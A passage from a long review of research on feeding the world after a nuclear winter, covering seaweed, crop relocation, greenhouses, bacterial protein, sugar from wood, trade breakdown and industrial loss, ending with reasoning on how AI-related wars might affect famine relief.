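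Past expansion has been much slower. Rivers and colleagues cite *Gracilaria* farms in the South China Sea that grew from 0.13 hectares in 2000 to 1,500 in 2011, doubling in area about every ten months. Those farmers weren't facing a famine, but the example shows that a plant's doubling time is a poor predictor of an industry's.

### How much seaweed people could eat

Most of the seaweed in the 45% estimate would become animal feed or biofuel, according to *Seaweed may be the key to feeding the world during nuclear winter* (2024) from LSU, another co-author's university. Diega gives a limit of 15% of human diets because of iodine, and Rivers and colleagues use 10%. In a severe famine, the rest of the seaweed would add little food. People would already be eating the grain that now goes to animals and biofuel, so replacing it with seaweed would free no more grain. If chickens ate seaweed worth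 30% of human calorie needs, they would return less than 4% of those needs as food, at eight calories of feed for each calorie of food.

The body needs a little iodine, but too much can disturb the thyroid gland. At the 2,232 kilocalories per dry kilogram that Hinge and colleagues assume, 94 grams of dry seaweed a day would supply a tenth of a person's calories. *Managing Terrorism or Accidental Nuclear Errors, Preparing for Iodine-131 Emergencies* reports about 16 micrograms of iodine per gram of nori, the seaweed around sushi, so 94 grams would contain about 1.5 milligrams. That is within the 1–2 milligrams that Rivers and colleagues consider safe but well above the 0.6-milligram limit in *Iodine and plant-based diets*, which would allow nori to supply only about 4% of a person's calories. The kelp granules in *Managing Terrorism* had 500 times as much iodine as nori, so a few grams a day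 would be far too much.

Washing and boiling remove some iodine, and a starving population might reasonably accept a thyroid risk. People outside East Asia may also get fewer calories from seaweed than the label lists, as García Martínez and colleagues point out, because they may lack the gut bacteria that help many East Asians break it down.

Supplying even a tenth of the world's calories would take about 280 million tonnes of dry seaweed a year. IUFoST, an international union of food scientists, puts world production in 2022 at 37.8 million tonnes of wet seaweed, which would dry to about 4 million. Hinge and colleagues estimate that farmers in shallow water near ports could produce 250 million dry tonnes a year for $500 a tonne or less. At $500 a tonne, 2,100 kilocalories would cost about 47 cents before transport and processing. For up to $1,000 a tonne, output could reach about 750 million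 dry tonnes a year, with Indonesia, Nigeria and India the largest producers.

Drying accounts for about half the cost. The damp air of a nuclear winter would often prevent farmers in the most productive areas from drying seaweed outdoors, so they would need fuel to dry it. Machine drying takes about 10 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, almost four times the energy in the food. People near the coast could avoid drying by eating seaweed fresh. The cheapest farms use manual methods. If every farm in the 750-million-tonne case did so, growing the crop would occupy about 60 million full-time workers, not counting those who dried it.

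### Moving cold-tolerant crops towards the equator

The cheapest adaptation on land is to switch to crops that can handle the cold. Potatoes and canola (a type of rapeseed) tolerate cool weather, and wheat, barley and sugar beet can also survive some frost. After a 150 Tg war, much of the north would be too cold for any of them, but large parts of the tropics would probably stay free of frost during the growing season.

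In *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025) simulated six major crops under three nuclear war scenarios. If planting didn't change, output in the worst year fell by 23% with 16 Tg of soot, 53% with 47 Tg and 85% with 150 Tg. In the mild case, the best response was to plant more rice and maize, which yield many calories in warm weather. In the severe case, farmers had to switch much of their land to crops such as rapeseed, which could double food production.

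Even if relocating crops doubled the harvest, the harvest would be so small that a large gap would remain. In the rough budget for a 150 Tg war, doubling the harvest would cut the gap from 63% of what people need to 43%. If the initial crop loss were 85% rather than 90%, it would cut the gap from 53% to 23%. No other food that uses sunlight seems able to contribute as much as relocated crops.

Rivers and colleagues had earlier found a smaller gain in the coldest year, from 11% of normal yields to 17%. They assumed a ten-month delay and a shift in land use, with potatoes expanding from 1.7% of food cropland to 14% and rapeseed from 2.5% to 7%. Their estimate came from a single run of a crop model that applied the same change in climate to all tropical land. Most of the calories from rapeseed would come from oil, because nobody has established that people can safely eat the protein-rich meal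 left after pressing.

Tests on real plants give mixed support. In the growth chambers of Blouin and colleagues, wheat ripened under simulated tropical conditions but collapsed under temperate ones. In the field trial of *Shading decreases lodging resistance of wheat under different planting densities*, nets that blocked half the light over small plots left the wheat less able to stay upright. *Photosynthetic base of reduced grain yield by shading stress* reports that shade at a sensitive stage of development reduced the number of grains. But in the Mediterranean trial of *Wheat and barley can increase grain yield in shade*, the two crops yielded 19% more at half light than in full sun. Shade may have protected those plants from heat or drought, a benefit that would matter less in a cold year. No trial has combined weak light, cold, reduced rain and ordinary farm conditions.

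### Seed, soil and new farmland

It would be hard to find enough potatoes to plant. Farmers typically plant about 2 tonnes per hectare and harvest about 20. Expanding the potato area eightfold, as Rivers and colleagues assume, would mean planting about four-fifths of a normal world harvest instead of eating it. After a failed northern harvest there would be much less to plant, so the expansion would probably take several seasons. Rapeseed is far easier to expand, because a few kilograms of seed can sow a hectare that yields a tonne or more.

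Farmers could also sow wheat from food stores, if it still germinates and suits local conditions. Some northern varieties flower only after a long cold spell or when the days lengthen, so near the equator they might produce leaves but little grain. Traditional local varieties (landraces) are another source of seed. McLaughlin, Shi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Maladaptation in cereal crop landraces following a soot-producing climate catastrophe* that the existing diversity of landraces would not be enough in the most severe scenarios.

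Farmers could also clear more land. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that the world could double its cropland in less than a year, partly by clearing about 10 million square kilometres of young forest on gentle slopes. The main constraint would be a shortage of bulldozers and forestry machines, many of which are in northern countries that could no longer farm. Some land would need less work, including the 33 million hectares now used for cotton and the 22 million acres (about 9 million hectares) that American farmers have in a conservation scheme.

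New fields may yield much less than old ones, since many tropical soils are acidic or short of nutrients. Rivers and colleagues assume 100 kilograms of nitrogen fertiliser per hectare, about what Indian farmers used in 2017. They reason that fertiliser the north no longer needed could go to the tropics, which requires working factories and ships. Without fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation or machinery, wheat yields would fall by 37% and maize yields by 48% even in a normal climate, according to research that García Martínez and colleagues cite.

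*Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry* (Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues, 2025) examines a scenario in which farmers must rely on draught animals after a 150 Tg war. In this scenario, old and new fields together could feed more than half the world's population by the fourth year. That would help the survivors recover, but food stores would have run out about three years earlier.

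### What to plant in the first season

A farmer planting a few months after the war wouldn't know how cold it would get. The weather at that point would be a poor guide, because cooling might not peak until the second or third year. Forecasters could use satellite measurements of the smoke, but their forecast would still have to reach the farmer before planting.

Suppose a farmer in the tropical highlands can expect these harvests, in invented units:

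| Crop | Mild cooling | Severe cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 100 | 5 |
| Potatoes | 60 | 50 |
| Half of each | 80 | 27.5 |

Potatoes give the larger average harvest only if the chance of severe cooling is above 47%. But a family that needs 45 units to survive should plant potatoes even if severe cooling is unlikely, because potatoes are the only choice that feeds it either way. A government that can move food between regions could encourage maize in the warmest lowlands and potatoes higher up, which would use the land better than if every household planted potatoes as insurance.

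A single night of frost can ruin a well-chosen crop. Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023) report in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* that after Mount Tambora erupted in 1815, frosts struck parts of the United States in June and August and parts of China in July. Winter wheat can regain some of the frost hardiness it loses in a warm spell, but only until it starts to flower. Covering plants at night or sprinkling them with water can help on a small farm but is hardly feasible across a whole country.

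Farmers new to a crop could also sow it at the wrong time, miss a disease or lose the harvest in storage. The models don't include these errors. García Martínez and colleagues propose trials in which many farmers switch quickly to an unfamiliar crop. These trials would be cheap and would test one of the weakest assumptions in this work.

### Greenhouses of wood and plastic

A low-technology greenhouse for the tropics is a wooden frame covered in plastic film, with vents and no heating or lamps. Such buildings are common, and in 2019 greenhouses of all kinds covered about 1.3 million hectares. Rivers and colleagues report that building 250 million hectares in 36 months would be technically feasible, which would mean building the 2019 world total about every six days. In the model, greenhouse area reaches only 190 million hectares, partly because greenhouse food would be relatively expensive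 and in lower demand.

The plastic keeps crops warmer. Rivers and colleagues assume that a tropical greenhouse would be 9 °C colder than today's outdoor temperature, while an open field would be 12.5 °C colder. They treat yield as proportional to the warmth above the minimum a crop needs to grow. In their example, Manaus in Brazil, if the normal average is 26.6 °C, crops would have 14.1 °C outdoors and 17.6 °C under plastic. Wheat starts to grow at 4.4 °C, so its useful warmth rises from 9.7 to 13.2 degrees, or by 36%. For potatoes, which start at 7.2 °C, the gain is 51%. The paper swaps these two percentages, but the model uses only their average, 44%.

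This calculation leaves out light. Plastic blocks some of the sunlight, which would already be too weak, and García Martínez and colleagues list this as an unanswered question. An unheated greenhouse also gets its warmth from the sun, so it might warm the air by less than 3.5 °C under a dark sky. A field trial with shaded greenhouses could test both effects, but nobody seems to have run one.

García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that greenhouses could meet about 30% of the world's food needs after the first year, but greenhouses would add less than that if the same fields could have grown crops without them. In Rivers and colleagues' model, greenhouses cover 13.3% of cropland and raise yields there by 44%, so total crop production rises by about 6%. If crops were meeting 40% of human food needs, greenhouses would add between two and three percentage points. They would add more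 where uncovered crops would die.

Plastic film is the likely bottleneck for greenhouses. Covering 190 million hectares at a common thickness of 0.2 millimetres would take about 350 million tonnes, close to a year's world output of all plastics. Seaweed farms would need plastic too, but would produce more than 30 times as many calories per tonne of it. A hectare of seaweed takes about a third of a tonne of rope and yields at least 10 tonnes of dry food a year, while a hectare of greenhouse takes nearly 2 tonnes of film and adds about one tonne of grain if wheat would have yielded 2.2 tonnes in the open. A government short of plastic should therefore make rope first, at least until people are eating as much seaweed as they safely can.

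## Food made without sunlight

Seaweed, potatoes and greenhouse crops all need some sun. Growing crops under lamps would avoid this problem but use far too much energy. *Synthetic fat from petroleum as a resilient food for global catastrophes* (García Martínez, Alvarado and Denkenberger, 2021) cites an estimate that all the world's electricity could feed only about 5% of people this way. Making food without growing plants is more efficient. Some bacteria live on natural gas or hydrogen, and enzymes can turn wood into sugar. As with seaweed, most estimates of how much food these methods could supply come from ALLFED.

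### Protein from natural gas

Bacteria called methanotrophs feed on methane, the main component of natural gas. *Methane Single Cell Protein* (García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) describes a factory that would grow them for people to eat. Operators feed natural gas, pure oxygen, ammonia and minerals into a tank of water, where the bacteria multiply continuously. The operators draw off a broth that is only 1–3% bacteria by dry weight, heat it, and remove most of the water in centrifuges. A machine then breaks the cells open to make them easier to digest, and a hot-air dryer turns them into powder.

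Making a kilogram of powder takes 31–42 kilowatt-hours of energy, most of it in the gas, and the powder contains about 6 kilowatt-hours. It is 50–80% protein, with a good balance of amino acids, and also contains some fat, B vitamins and iron. Untreated powder is also 8–12% nucleic acids, the material of DNA and RNA, which can cause gout and kidney stones in large amounts. An adult would reach the safe limit for nucleic acids after eating 234 kilocalories of untreated powder. Heating the broth is meant to cut the nucleic acids to about 2%, which would make it safe in this respect to get a full day's protein from the powder. There are no public studies of how well people digest the powder, though fish digest it well.

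Meeting the whole world's protein needs would take 12–25% of current natural gas production. Oil companies now burn off, vent or pump back underground about 600 billion cubic metres of gas a year, which could supply at least half of the gas needed.

### Protein from hydrogen

Other bacteria live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, and a similar factory could grow them. *Potential of microbial protein from hydrogen for preventing mass starvation* (García Martínez, Egbejimba and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways to supply the gases. One uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and captures carbon dioxide from the air or factory exhaust. The other makes hydrogen and carbon dioxide from coal. Making a kilogram of powder takes about 0.43 kilograms of hydrogen and 2.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide. It also takes 38 kilowatt-hours of energy if the hydrogen comes from water and the carbon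 dioxide from air, or 27 if both come from coal.

Supplying everyone's protein would take 30–48% of the world's electricity or 7–11% of its coal. Each plant that runs on electricity would also need water-splitting equipment with 33 times the capacity of the refinery unit used for the study's cost estimates. A platinum shortage is a much smaller obstacle than the study suggests. Based on its own inputs, supplying all the world's calories would take about 600 tonnes of platinum, or three years of production, rather than the nearly 600,000 tonnes it reports.

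Food factories that run on hydrogen cost more than those that run on methane, so they make most sense where there is coal or spare electricity but no natural gas. *Power-to-food* (García Martínez, Lazouski and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve ways of making food from carbon dioxide and finds that hydrogen-eating bacteria and synthetic fats use energy most efficiently.

### Sugar from wood

Wood and straw consist mostly of cellulose and hemicellulose, long chains of sugars that people can't digest, held together by lignin, a tough material. To extract the sugar, a factory chips the wood, treats it to loosen the lignin and adds enzymes that cut the chains apart. It then presses out the lignin, which it can burn for heat, and concentrates the sugar. The treatment that loosens the lignin can also produce furfural, a toxic chemical that the factory would have to remove.

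About 2.7 kilograms of dry wood would yield sugar with as much food energy as one kilogram of ordinary carbohydrate. The sugar would provide no protein, fat or vitamins, and the US Institute of Medicine advises getting no more than 25% of calories from added sugar.

The main attraction of making sugar in existing factories is that they already have much of the equipment. Throup, García Martínez and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid repurposing of pulp and paper mills, biorefineries, and breweries*, compared them with a sugar factory designed by a US government laboratory. Paper mills had 85% of the necessary equipment by cost, refineries that make ethanol from maize or sugarcane had just over 60%, and breweries had 38%. Converting an average paper mill would take 19 weeks and $57 million. A new factory with three times the output would take 28 weeks and $821 million. Sugar from converted mills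 would cost about 82 cents a kilogram in shops.

Throup and colleagues estimate that converted factories could start producing sugar after five months and supply 28% of the world's calories after nine, about as much as all the world's paper mills could make. They extrapolated the number of mills, 4,257, from Europe. They also count some of the mills' existing machinery as adequate, though they acknowledge it would probably need upgrading, and they don't consider how the wood would reach the mills.

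### From one plant to millions of people

All these estimates of speed assume that builders could redirect the $489 billion a year that the chemical, power, paper and similar industries invest, and would work around the clock. A site that operated for 168 hours a week instead of 40 would ideally finish in 24% of the usual time. The studies use 32% to allow for less productive night shifts, and raise their estimates of construction costs by nearly half.

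A methane plant built this way would cost $481 million, take 27 weeks to build and make 100,800 tonnes of powder a year. The number of plants under construction at any one time would be

$489 billion × (27 ÷ 52) ÷ $481 million ≈ 528.

At about 5,260 kilocalories per kilogram, and with 12% of the food wasted, one plant could supply all the calories for

100,800,000 × 5,260 × 0.88 ÷ (2,100 × 365) ≈ 610,000 people.

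If the powder is 65% protein, the same plant could instead meet the protein needs of 2.6 million people, at 60 grams each per day. The table shows the same powder measured in two ways. The model includes four weeks for planning and assumes each plant runs at half capacity for its first 22 weeks.

| Time after the war | Plants finished | People it could supply with all their calories | People it could supply with all their protein |
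|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 528 | 160 million | 0.7 billion |
| 2 years | 1,584 | 800 million | 3.5 billion |
| 3 years | 2,640 | 1.4 billion | 6.3 billion |

These results agree with those of García Martínez and colleagues, who estimate that methane plants could supply 7–11% of the world's protein, but only 2% of its calories, at the end of the first year. Meeting everyone's protein needs would take 2.5 to 4.5 years. The powder would sell for $3–5 a kilogram, so a person's daily protein would cost about 30–50 cents. The estimates for hydrogen plants are 3–10% of the world's protein after one year and 3 to 10 years to meet everyone's needs.

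Methane plants would produce their first protein powder after about seven months, when the world's food stores might already be gone, and they would do little to fill the calorie gap in the first two years. García Martínez and colleagues therefore recommend building only enough of them to meet protein needs. Converting paper mills to make food produces about seven times as many calories per dollar invested as building methane plants.

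The assumption that planning would take four weeks is probably the least safe. It is based on the COVID-19 pandemic, when factories switched to making hand sanitiser, masks and ventilators. Throup's team used a US laboratory's sugar plant as a model, but that laboratory allows a year for design and organisation. If methane plants also needed a year, the first would open 18 months after the war, about a year after stores ran out. Round-the-clock work would also require about four crews at every site, and it wouldn't make reactors, centrifuges or dryers arrive any sooner.

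The estimates for different foods can't be added together, because each study assumes that the whole first-year budget of $489 billion goes to its own food. Converting every paper mill would cost about $243 billion, half of that budget, leaving far less for protein plants.

The budget could also be larger. Throup and colleagues point to the Second World War, when the US government asked carmakers for aircraft parts in October 1940 and one division of General Motors was making 350 aircraft engines a month by the following March. However, the United States was not yet at war, and its factories were undamaged. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that if the whole construction industry could build methane plants, the plants could supply all the world's calories in just over a year. With the $489 billion budget, it would take about ten years. The time needed depends heavily on what builders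 can achieve, and an earlier estimate by Denkenberger and Pearce was six months.

### Synthetic fat, leaf protein and mushrooms

Few resilient foods contain much fat, but factories can make it without plants or animals. During a shortage in 1939, German chemists developed a way to turn paraffin wax, a by-product of making liquid fuel from coal, into a kind of margarine. They broke the wax into fatty acids by reacting it with oxygen, then purified the acids and combined them with glycerol. García Martínez and colleagues propose doing the same with wax from petroleum, and estimate that factories could meet between 16% and 100% of the world's fat needs after a year.

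It is unclear whether the German fat was safe. Its makers tested it on 6,000 people over three years and judged it a satisfactory substitute for natural fat. But it contained unusual fatty acids that may harm the kidneys and bones, and some researchers thought people could tolerate only 10–20 grams a day. A person who needs 15% of their calories from fat would need about 35 grams a day. Better purification might solve this, but it would need testing before a catastrophe.

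Leaf protein comes from grass, clover or alfalfa, so it still needs some sunlight. Factories crush the leaves and separate the protein from the fibre, which people can't digest. Since most of a leaf is water and fibre, this yields few calories unless the factory also turns the fibre into sugar. In *Global potential of integrated biorefineries for leaf protein and sugar*, Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2026) estimate that the protein and sugar together could meet about 5% of the world's calorie needs within a year. They also think that leaf factories could supply enough protein for everyone within two years. In a severe nuclear winter, farmers would first have to grow several times as much clover, alfalfa and similar crops as they do today.

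Mushrooms can grow on logs in the dark, but they are mostly water, and the fungus uses up much of the wood's energy as it grows. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (Pham, García Martínez and colleagues, 2022) left mushrooms, leaf protein and synthetic fat out of its proposed diets because of concerns about cost and the calories available. It included bacterial protein and sugar from wood, and found that a mix of resilient foods could prevent life-threatening deficiencies if countries prepared well.

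### What companies have built

The methane process already works commercially, but mainly for animal feed. *Biological conversion of methane to organic molecules* lists Calysta and Unibio as companies that have brought such feed to market. Calysta and the feed company Adisseo built a plant in Chongqing, China, that was designed to make 20,000 tonnes a year. Supplying the world's protein would take 243–388 million tonnes of powder a year, so even ten plants of that size would provide less than 0.1% of that amount. The plants would also need extra equipment to remove nucleic acids before people could safely rely on the powder.

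Production from hydrogen is much smaller. The Finnish company Solar Foods grows protein for people to eat in a factory near Helsinki, which opened in 2024 with a planned capacity of 160 tonnes a year, enough protein for about 4,000 people. IMechE, the British engineering institution, presents the factory as proof that protein can be made in a single building in a harsh northern climate. The Food Standards Agency's *Top emerging UK food innovations* lists gas fermentation (growing microbes on gas) among technologies likely to reach British shops between 2025 and 2035.

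Synthetic fat is at an even earlier stage. In March 2025, the American start-up Savor offered samples of butter made without plants or animals, according to FoodNavigator's *‘Revolutionary sustainable fats’ from carbon promise to cut emissions* (2025).

Companies that make ethanol from wood and straw must first extract the sugar, so their factories could make sugar for food instead. In 2012 the US Department of Agriculture expected these companies to have a capacity of 40 billion litres of ethanol a year by 2020. Throup and colleagues report that they reached about 1.4 billion. Those factories could have made roughly 2 million tonnes of sugar a year, enough to meet 0.1% of the world's calorie needs. Capacity fell short partly because the companies had to compete with cheap fuel, which would matter less in a famine, but the shortfall is still a reason to doubt forecasts of rapid expansion.

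Any plants built in peacetime would provide a head start, because they could supply food soon after the war without waiting for new construction.

### Dependence on surviving industry

These foods depend on working gas fields, power stations, steelworks and chemical plants, and on engineers to run them. A nuclear war could destroy many of these in the same week that it darkened the sky. The methane and hydrogen studies assume that world industry remains largely intact, so their findings apply better to a volcanic winter than to a nuclear winter.

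Throup and colleagues consider a war between NATO and Russia, but assume that the damage to industry and the fall in population cancel out, since there would be fewer people to feed. This seems much too optimistic. For the largest war, Xia's team assumed direct deaths equal to only about 4% of today's population, so the losses would balance only if the war destroyed an equally small share of the industry needed to build the plants. Much of that industry is in the countries that would be fighting.

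Damage in one place can also stop production in another. A methane plant needs gas, electricity, oxygen, ammonia, clean water and spare parts. If each had an independent 90% chance of being available, the plant would have all six only 53% of the time. García Martínez and colleagues warn that the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the ground could disable power grids far from any burning city.

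Countries outside the war would have the best chance of making food this way. Brazil, for example, has large pulp mills, sugarcane refineries and plenty of wood, so it might be able to make sugar from wood even if northern industry were destroyed. It would still need enzymes, chemicals and replacement parts, some of which it now imports.

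## Whether the food would reach survivors

Separate estimates for each food can't show whether a whole food system would work, because the foods compete for the same money and factories, and a surplus in one country may never reach another. Rivers and colleagues combined most of the measures in one model of a 150 Tg nuclear winter. It covers the first ten years month by month and calculates when to eat stored grain, slaughter animals and harvest seaweed so that as many people as possible have enough food in the worst month. The model assumes that each person gets either 2,100 kilocalories a day or nothing.

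The measures come in stages. Under "simple adaptations", biofuel makers stop using food crops after six months, farmers stop feeding edible grain to animals after 12, and high prices cut waste from about a quarter of food to less than a tenth. Rationing spreads stored food over the coldest years instead of using it all in the first. Putting people first means giving no edible grain to fuel plants or animals, except some dairy herds, while anyone is short of food. The final stage adds resilient foods: relocated crops, seaweed, greenhouse crops, sugar from wood and protein from methane.

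| Measures in place | People fed without food trade | People fed with food trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Simple adaptations | 29% | 52% |
| Also rationing | 37% | – |
| Also people before animals and fuel | 51% | 69% |
| Also resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

Better use of ordinary food raises the share from 15% to 51% without any new foods or trade. From there, trade alone adds 18 percentage points and resilient foods alone add 17, but the two together add 58 because trade lets countries share their surpluses. A coastal country, for example, could soon grow more seaweed than its people can eat, and the extra saves lives only if it can be shipped inland or abroad. Without rationing, resilient foods add only 11 points in a world without trade.

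Even in the best result, the world would no longer have enough food if just a twelfth of it spoiled, got stuck in a port or cost too much. The model also starts with enough stored food to feed everyone for 12 months, twice what García Martínez and colleagues estimate. If countries held on to the reserves they normally keep between harvests, the share of people fed with rationing but no trade would fall from 37% to 28%. Rivers and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on how many people would survive the famine, because the model leaves out continued fighting, riots, broken infrastructure and economic collapse.

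### Lost trade and hoarding

The first favourable assumption is that countries keep trading food. Without trade, the best case falls from 109% to 68%, which would leave about 2.5 billion people without food. Timing also matters more without trade. In the model, Nigeria has small food stores and a late growing season, so many people there would starve before the new foods were ready.

In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) estimated how much trade would survive if no government banned exports. They took the 2022 trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans and cut each country's exports by the percentage its harvest would fall. With 16 Tg of soot, a considerable number of countries would lose 40% or more of their imports. With 37 Tg, most would lose between half and all of them, and with 150 Tg, most would lose nearly all.

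Wheat trade would depend heavily on Australia, the only major exporter left in the 37 Tg case. Rice trade would fall less, with most countries losing 30–50% of their rice imports, because India is the largest exporter and would stay fairly warm. But the 37 Tg case represents a war between India and Pakistan with 250 nuclear weapons, so India might have little rice to spare and few working ports.

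Jehn and colleagues assume that exports would fall in line with harvests, which is probably too optimistic because governments would try to feed their own people first. Suppose a country harvests 100 units of grain, uses 60 at home and exports 40, and then loses 30% of its harvest. Under their assumption, it would export 28. If its government protected home use, only 10 would be left to export. But if half of the home use were animal feed and the government stopped that use, the country could still export 40.

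Governments have restricted exports over much smaller shocks than a nuclear winter. Several banned rice exports in 2007–08, and others restricted food exports in 2020, during the pandemic, and in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Rivers and colleagues think that bans by a few large exporters could lead most other countries to follow. They also think some trade could survive, because Australia and Argentina would have food to spare and a country might send food early in return for supplies later. Governments that knew how to produce resilient foods might also be less afraid to export grain.

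Agreements to keep trading would be easier to reach before a war. In *Where on Earth is safest from global catastrophe?*, one researcher told Wild that the chance of a good compromise "seems slim" once a catastrophe has happened. An exporter could still break a peacetime promise if its own voters were hungry. The promise would be more credible if it covered fuel, fertiliser and spare parts as well as food, because a food exporter that broke it would then lose imports it needed.

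### Missing fertiliser, fuel and electricity

In the model's version without food trade, countries still trade fertiliser, seed and machinery, and industry keeps running. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, tested how likely that is. They estimated the area each weapon would destroy and compared it with a map of industrial sites. They then used seven past disruptions, from hurricanes to the Second World War, to estimate how far output falls when part of an industry is lost.

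In the study's main case, Russia hits the United States with 2,030 warheads and suffers similar damage in return. Industrial output falls by about 58% in each country and by at least 20% worldwide. In another version, the war destroys only 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure but cuts output by up to 25%, because surviving factories lose their suppliers. Seven cases, none of them a nuclear war, are a thin basis for such a large multiplier. But the result makes it hard to accept Throup and colleagues' assumption that lost industry and lost population would roughly cancel out.

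The new food factories would face the same shortages. A government could help by giving them first claim on gas and power, but it would need a plan that identified those factories.

Electromagnetic pulses could disable power grids. Without electricity, many towns would also lose their water pumps and cold stores. In the 2025 appeal posted as JuanGarcia, García Martínez calls electromagnetic pulse attacks very likely over the United States and the European Union in a full-scale war, even if other regions escape them. Blouin and colleagues say the effects of these pulses on industry are poorly understood.

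Jehn and colleagues also modelled a worldwide loss of infrastructure that stops the production of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. This loss alone cuts most countries' food imports by 25–50%. When it is combined with 37 Tg of soot, many countries lose 70–100% of their food imports. The combined loss is smaller than the sum of the two separate losses, because a lack of fertiliser can't further reduce the harvest from a field that is already too cold for wheat.

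Relocated crops and hand-built seaweed farms would be least affected by a long power cut, although they would still need seed, rope and transport. García Martínez listed research on the combined loss of sunlight and industry among the projects that needed donations. By then, ALLFED had halved its team.

### When people can't pay

Famines can happen where there is food but people can't afford it. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that people are fed whether or not they can pay, yet it relies on high prices to cut waste. Rivers and colleagues assume that food prices triple, and they expect the real increase to be larger. Such prices would stop rich households from throwing food away, but many poor households couldn't afford enough food. A family that spends a fifth of its income on food would have to spend three-fifths to buy the same amount. If it also lost half of its income,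 that food would cost 120% of what it earned.

Economists have barely studied this. *End time economics* (Jehn, 2026) identifies only one study that models food prices after a nuclear war, by Hochman and colleagues in 2022. In that study, a small war between India and Pakistan cuts the world's calories by 10–12%. Prices jump, then soon fall as farmers switch from livestock and vegetables to staple crops. But the study leaves out the damage from the explosions and assumes that world trade continues as before. It shows how a working market might adapt to a bad harvest, but gives little indication of how a market would function if its banks, insurers and shipping companies had failed.

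Those failures could spread further now than during the Cold War, when the Western and Eastern economies were largely separate. NTI (2025) counts nearly 400 trade agreements in the 2020s, up from around 50 in the 1950s. An importing country might find a willing seller and a ship but no bank able to handle the payment. Governments could barter, or agree on emergency credit in advance.

Rationing and price controls can protect the poor if the state still works. In Britain during the Second World War, the poorest people ate better than before. But Britain was still importing food, and its government had prepared for rationing before the fighting started.

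### ALLFED's median war

The 150 Tg case is close to the worst that researchers consider plausible. García Martínez gives ALLFED's median expectation for a full-scale war between NATO and Russia, which is much milder:

- about 30 Tg of soot, which cuts crop yields by about 35%
- disruption of a third to a half of the world's industry
- a further yield loss of about 20% from missing fertiliser and other inputs
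- widespread breakdown of trade.

The appeal doesn't explain how ALLFED arrived at these figures, and the amount of soot is as disputed as in any other scenario. The industrial loss is well above Blouin and colleagues' minimum of 20%. They expect financial panic, electromagnetic pulses and attacks on other NATO countries to raise their figure but don't estimate by how much.

If the two yield losses multiply, 52% of the normal harvest remains (0.65 × 0.80). Normal crop output is about twice what people need, so this would cover about 105% of human needs if people ate all of it. If the losses instead add up to 55%, the remaining crops would cover 91%, and stored food could fill the gap for a few years. But if livestock and biofuel plants kept their usual shares of the crops, people would get only 50–58% of what they need.

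In ALLFED's own median war scenario, the world could probably feed everyone without resilient foods. The greatest benefit would come from diverting animal feed to people and moving grain to the countries that lacked it. Resilient foods would matter most where imports had stopped, and as insurance against a war that produced more soot than expected.

### A bombed country, an importer and an exporter

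The United States has good farmland and large harvests in normal years, but in a 150 Tg winter most of its soil would be too cold to farm. In the model, countries outside the tropics rely mainly on sugar from wood and protein from methane, so the bombed countries would depend most on factories just when they had lost more than half of their industrial output. Frozen ground could also damage most piped water systems north of 25° latitude, according to *No place to hide* (Jehn et al., 2026). Survivors might need food aid from countries that had stayed out of the war, and those countries might not want to send it.

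A neutral country that imports its food could starve even if no bomb fell on it. Egypt, Indonesia and Türkiye are among the countries that lose the most wheat in the 37 Tg case, and Türkiye alone loses about 8 million tonnes. Indonesia could replace some of its lost imports itself because it has large forests and warm seas for growing seaweed. Mongolia, which could lose nearly all of its imported wheat, is cold and has no coast. A grain reserve and a reliable supplier would probably help such a country more than any new food technology.

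Argentina could still export food in a severe nuclear winter. *Food Security in Argentina* (2023), a proposal by Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking network of risk researchers, estimates that yields would fall by up to 73% in a 150 Tg winter. Argentina normally grows more than ten times the calories its people need, and it would still grow about four times what they need. New farmland, relocated crops and other measures could raise that to between five and seven times, enough to feed almost 300 million people abroad, or less than 4% of the world's population. But if Argentina kept making meat and biofuel as usual, it would barely feed itself.

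Some of the proposal's targets are very ambitious, such as expanding greenhouses from 6,500 hectares to 2.3 million in two years. In 2020, Argentina made less than half of the fertiliser it used. The more practical measures include rationing, as well as buying crops from farmers in advance and guaranteeing them a minimum price so that they have the money and confidence to plant unfamiliar crops. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales also names the government offices that would carry out each task.

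It remains a proposal. In a foreword, the official who ran Argentina's national risk system acknowledged that the country's disaster plan did not cover a sudden loss of sunlight, and hoped that the next plan would draw on the report. New Zealand, another food exporter far from likely targets, has a similar gap in its planning. Boyd and Wilson (2025) criticise its government's draft briefing on long-term hazards for focusing on familiar local disasters and leaving out nuclear war.

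*No place to hide* suggests that Australia is the most resilient country in the world, but it bases this largely on how often the literature mentions a country's strengths, and Australia also depends on trade. The review proposes that Australia and New Zealand store food and seeds and coordinate an international response. After a war, Australia's decision whether to export wheat could determine whether people in several other countries ate. ALLFED has worked with Australian federal officials, but in late 2025 it was still seeking $90,000–130,000 for a national food strategy.

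### How the type of AI-caused war would affect relief

Nobody seems to have studied how the cause of a nuclear war would affect famine relief, so any comparison between AI-caused wars relies on reasoning alone.

A false alarm could start a war that neither government wanted. If leaders discovered the mistake quickly, they might stop after a few explosions. A single 100-kiloton weapon could kill or injure 300,000 people, but it wouldn't darken the sky, so resilient foods would not be needed. If the exchange burned hundreds of cities, it would do as much damage as a deliberate war of the same size. The fighting might still end sooner, which would let ships sail and neutral governments deal with both sides. But an accident gives no warning, whereas in a crisis that built up over months, governments could fill their grain stores and move fuel and spare parts out of cities.

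A war over AI dominance would probably be worse for relief. Each side might use cyberattacks to cut power to the other's data centres, and the damage could spread to ports, water systems and food companies. Fighting might continue after the nuclear exchange if either side believed the other could still finish its AI project. Neither would want to ship fuel or machine parts that could help its enemy rebuild. The closest modelled case combines lost sunlight with lost infrastructure, and in it many countries lose 70–100% of their food imports.

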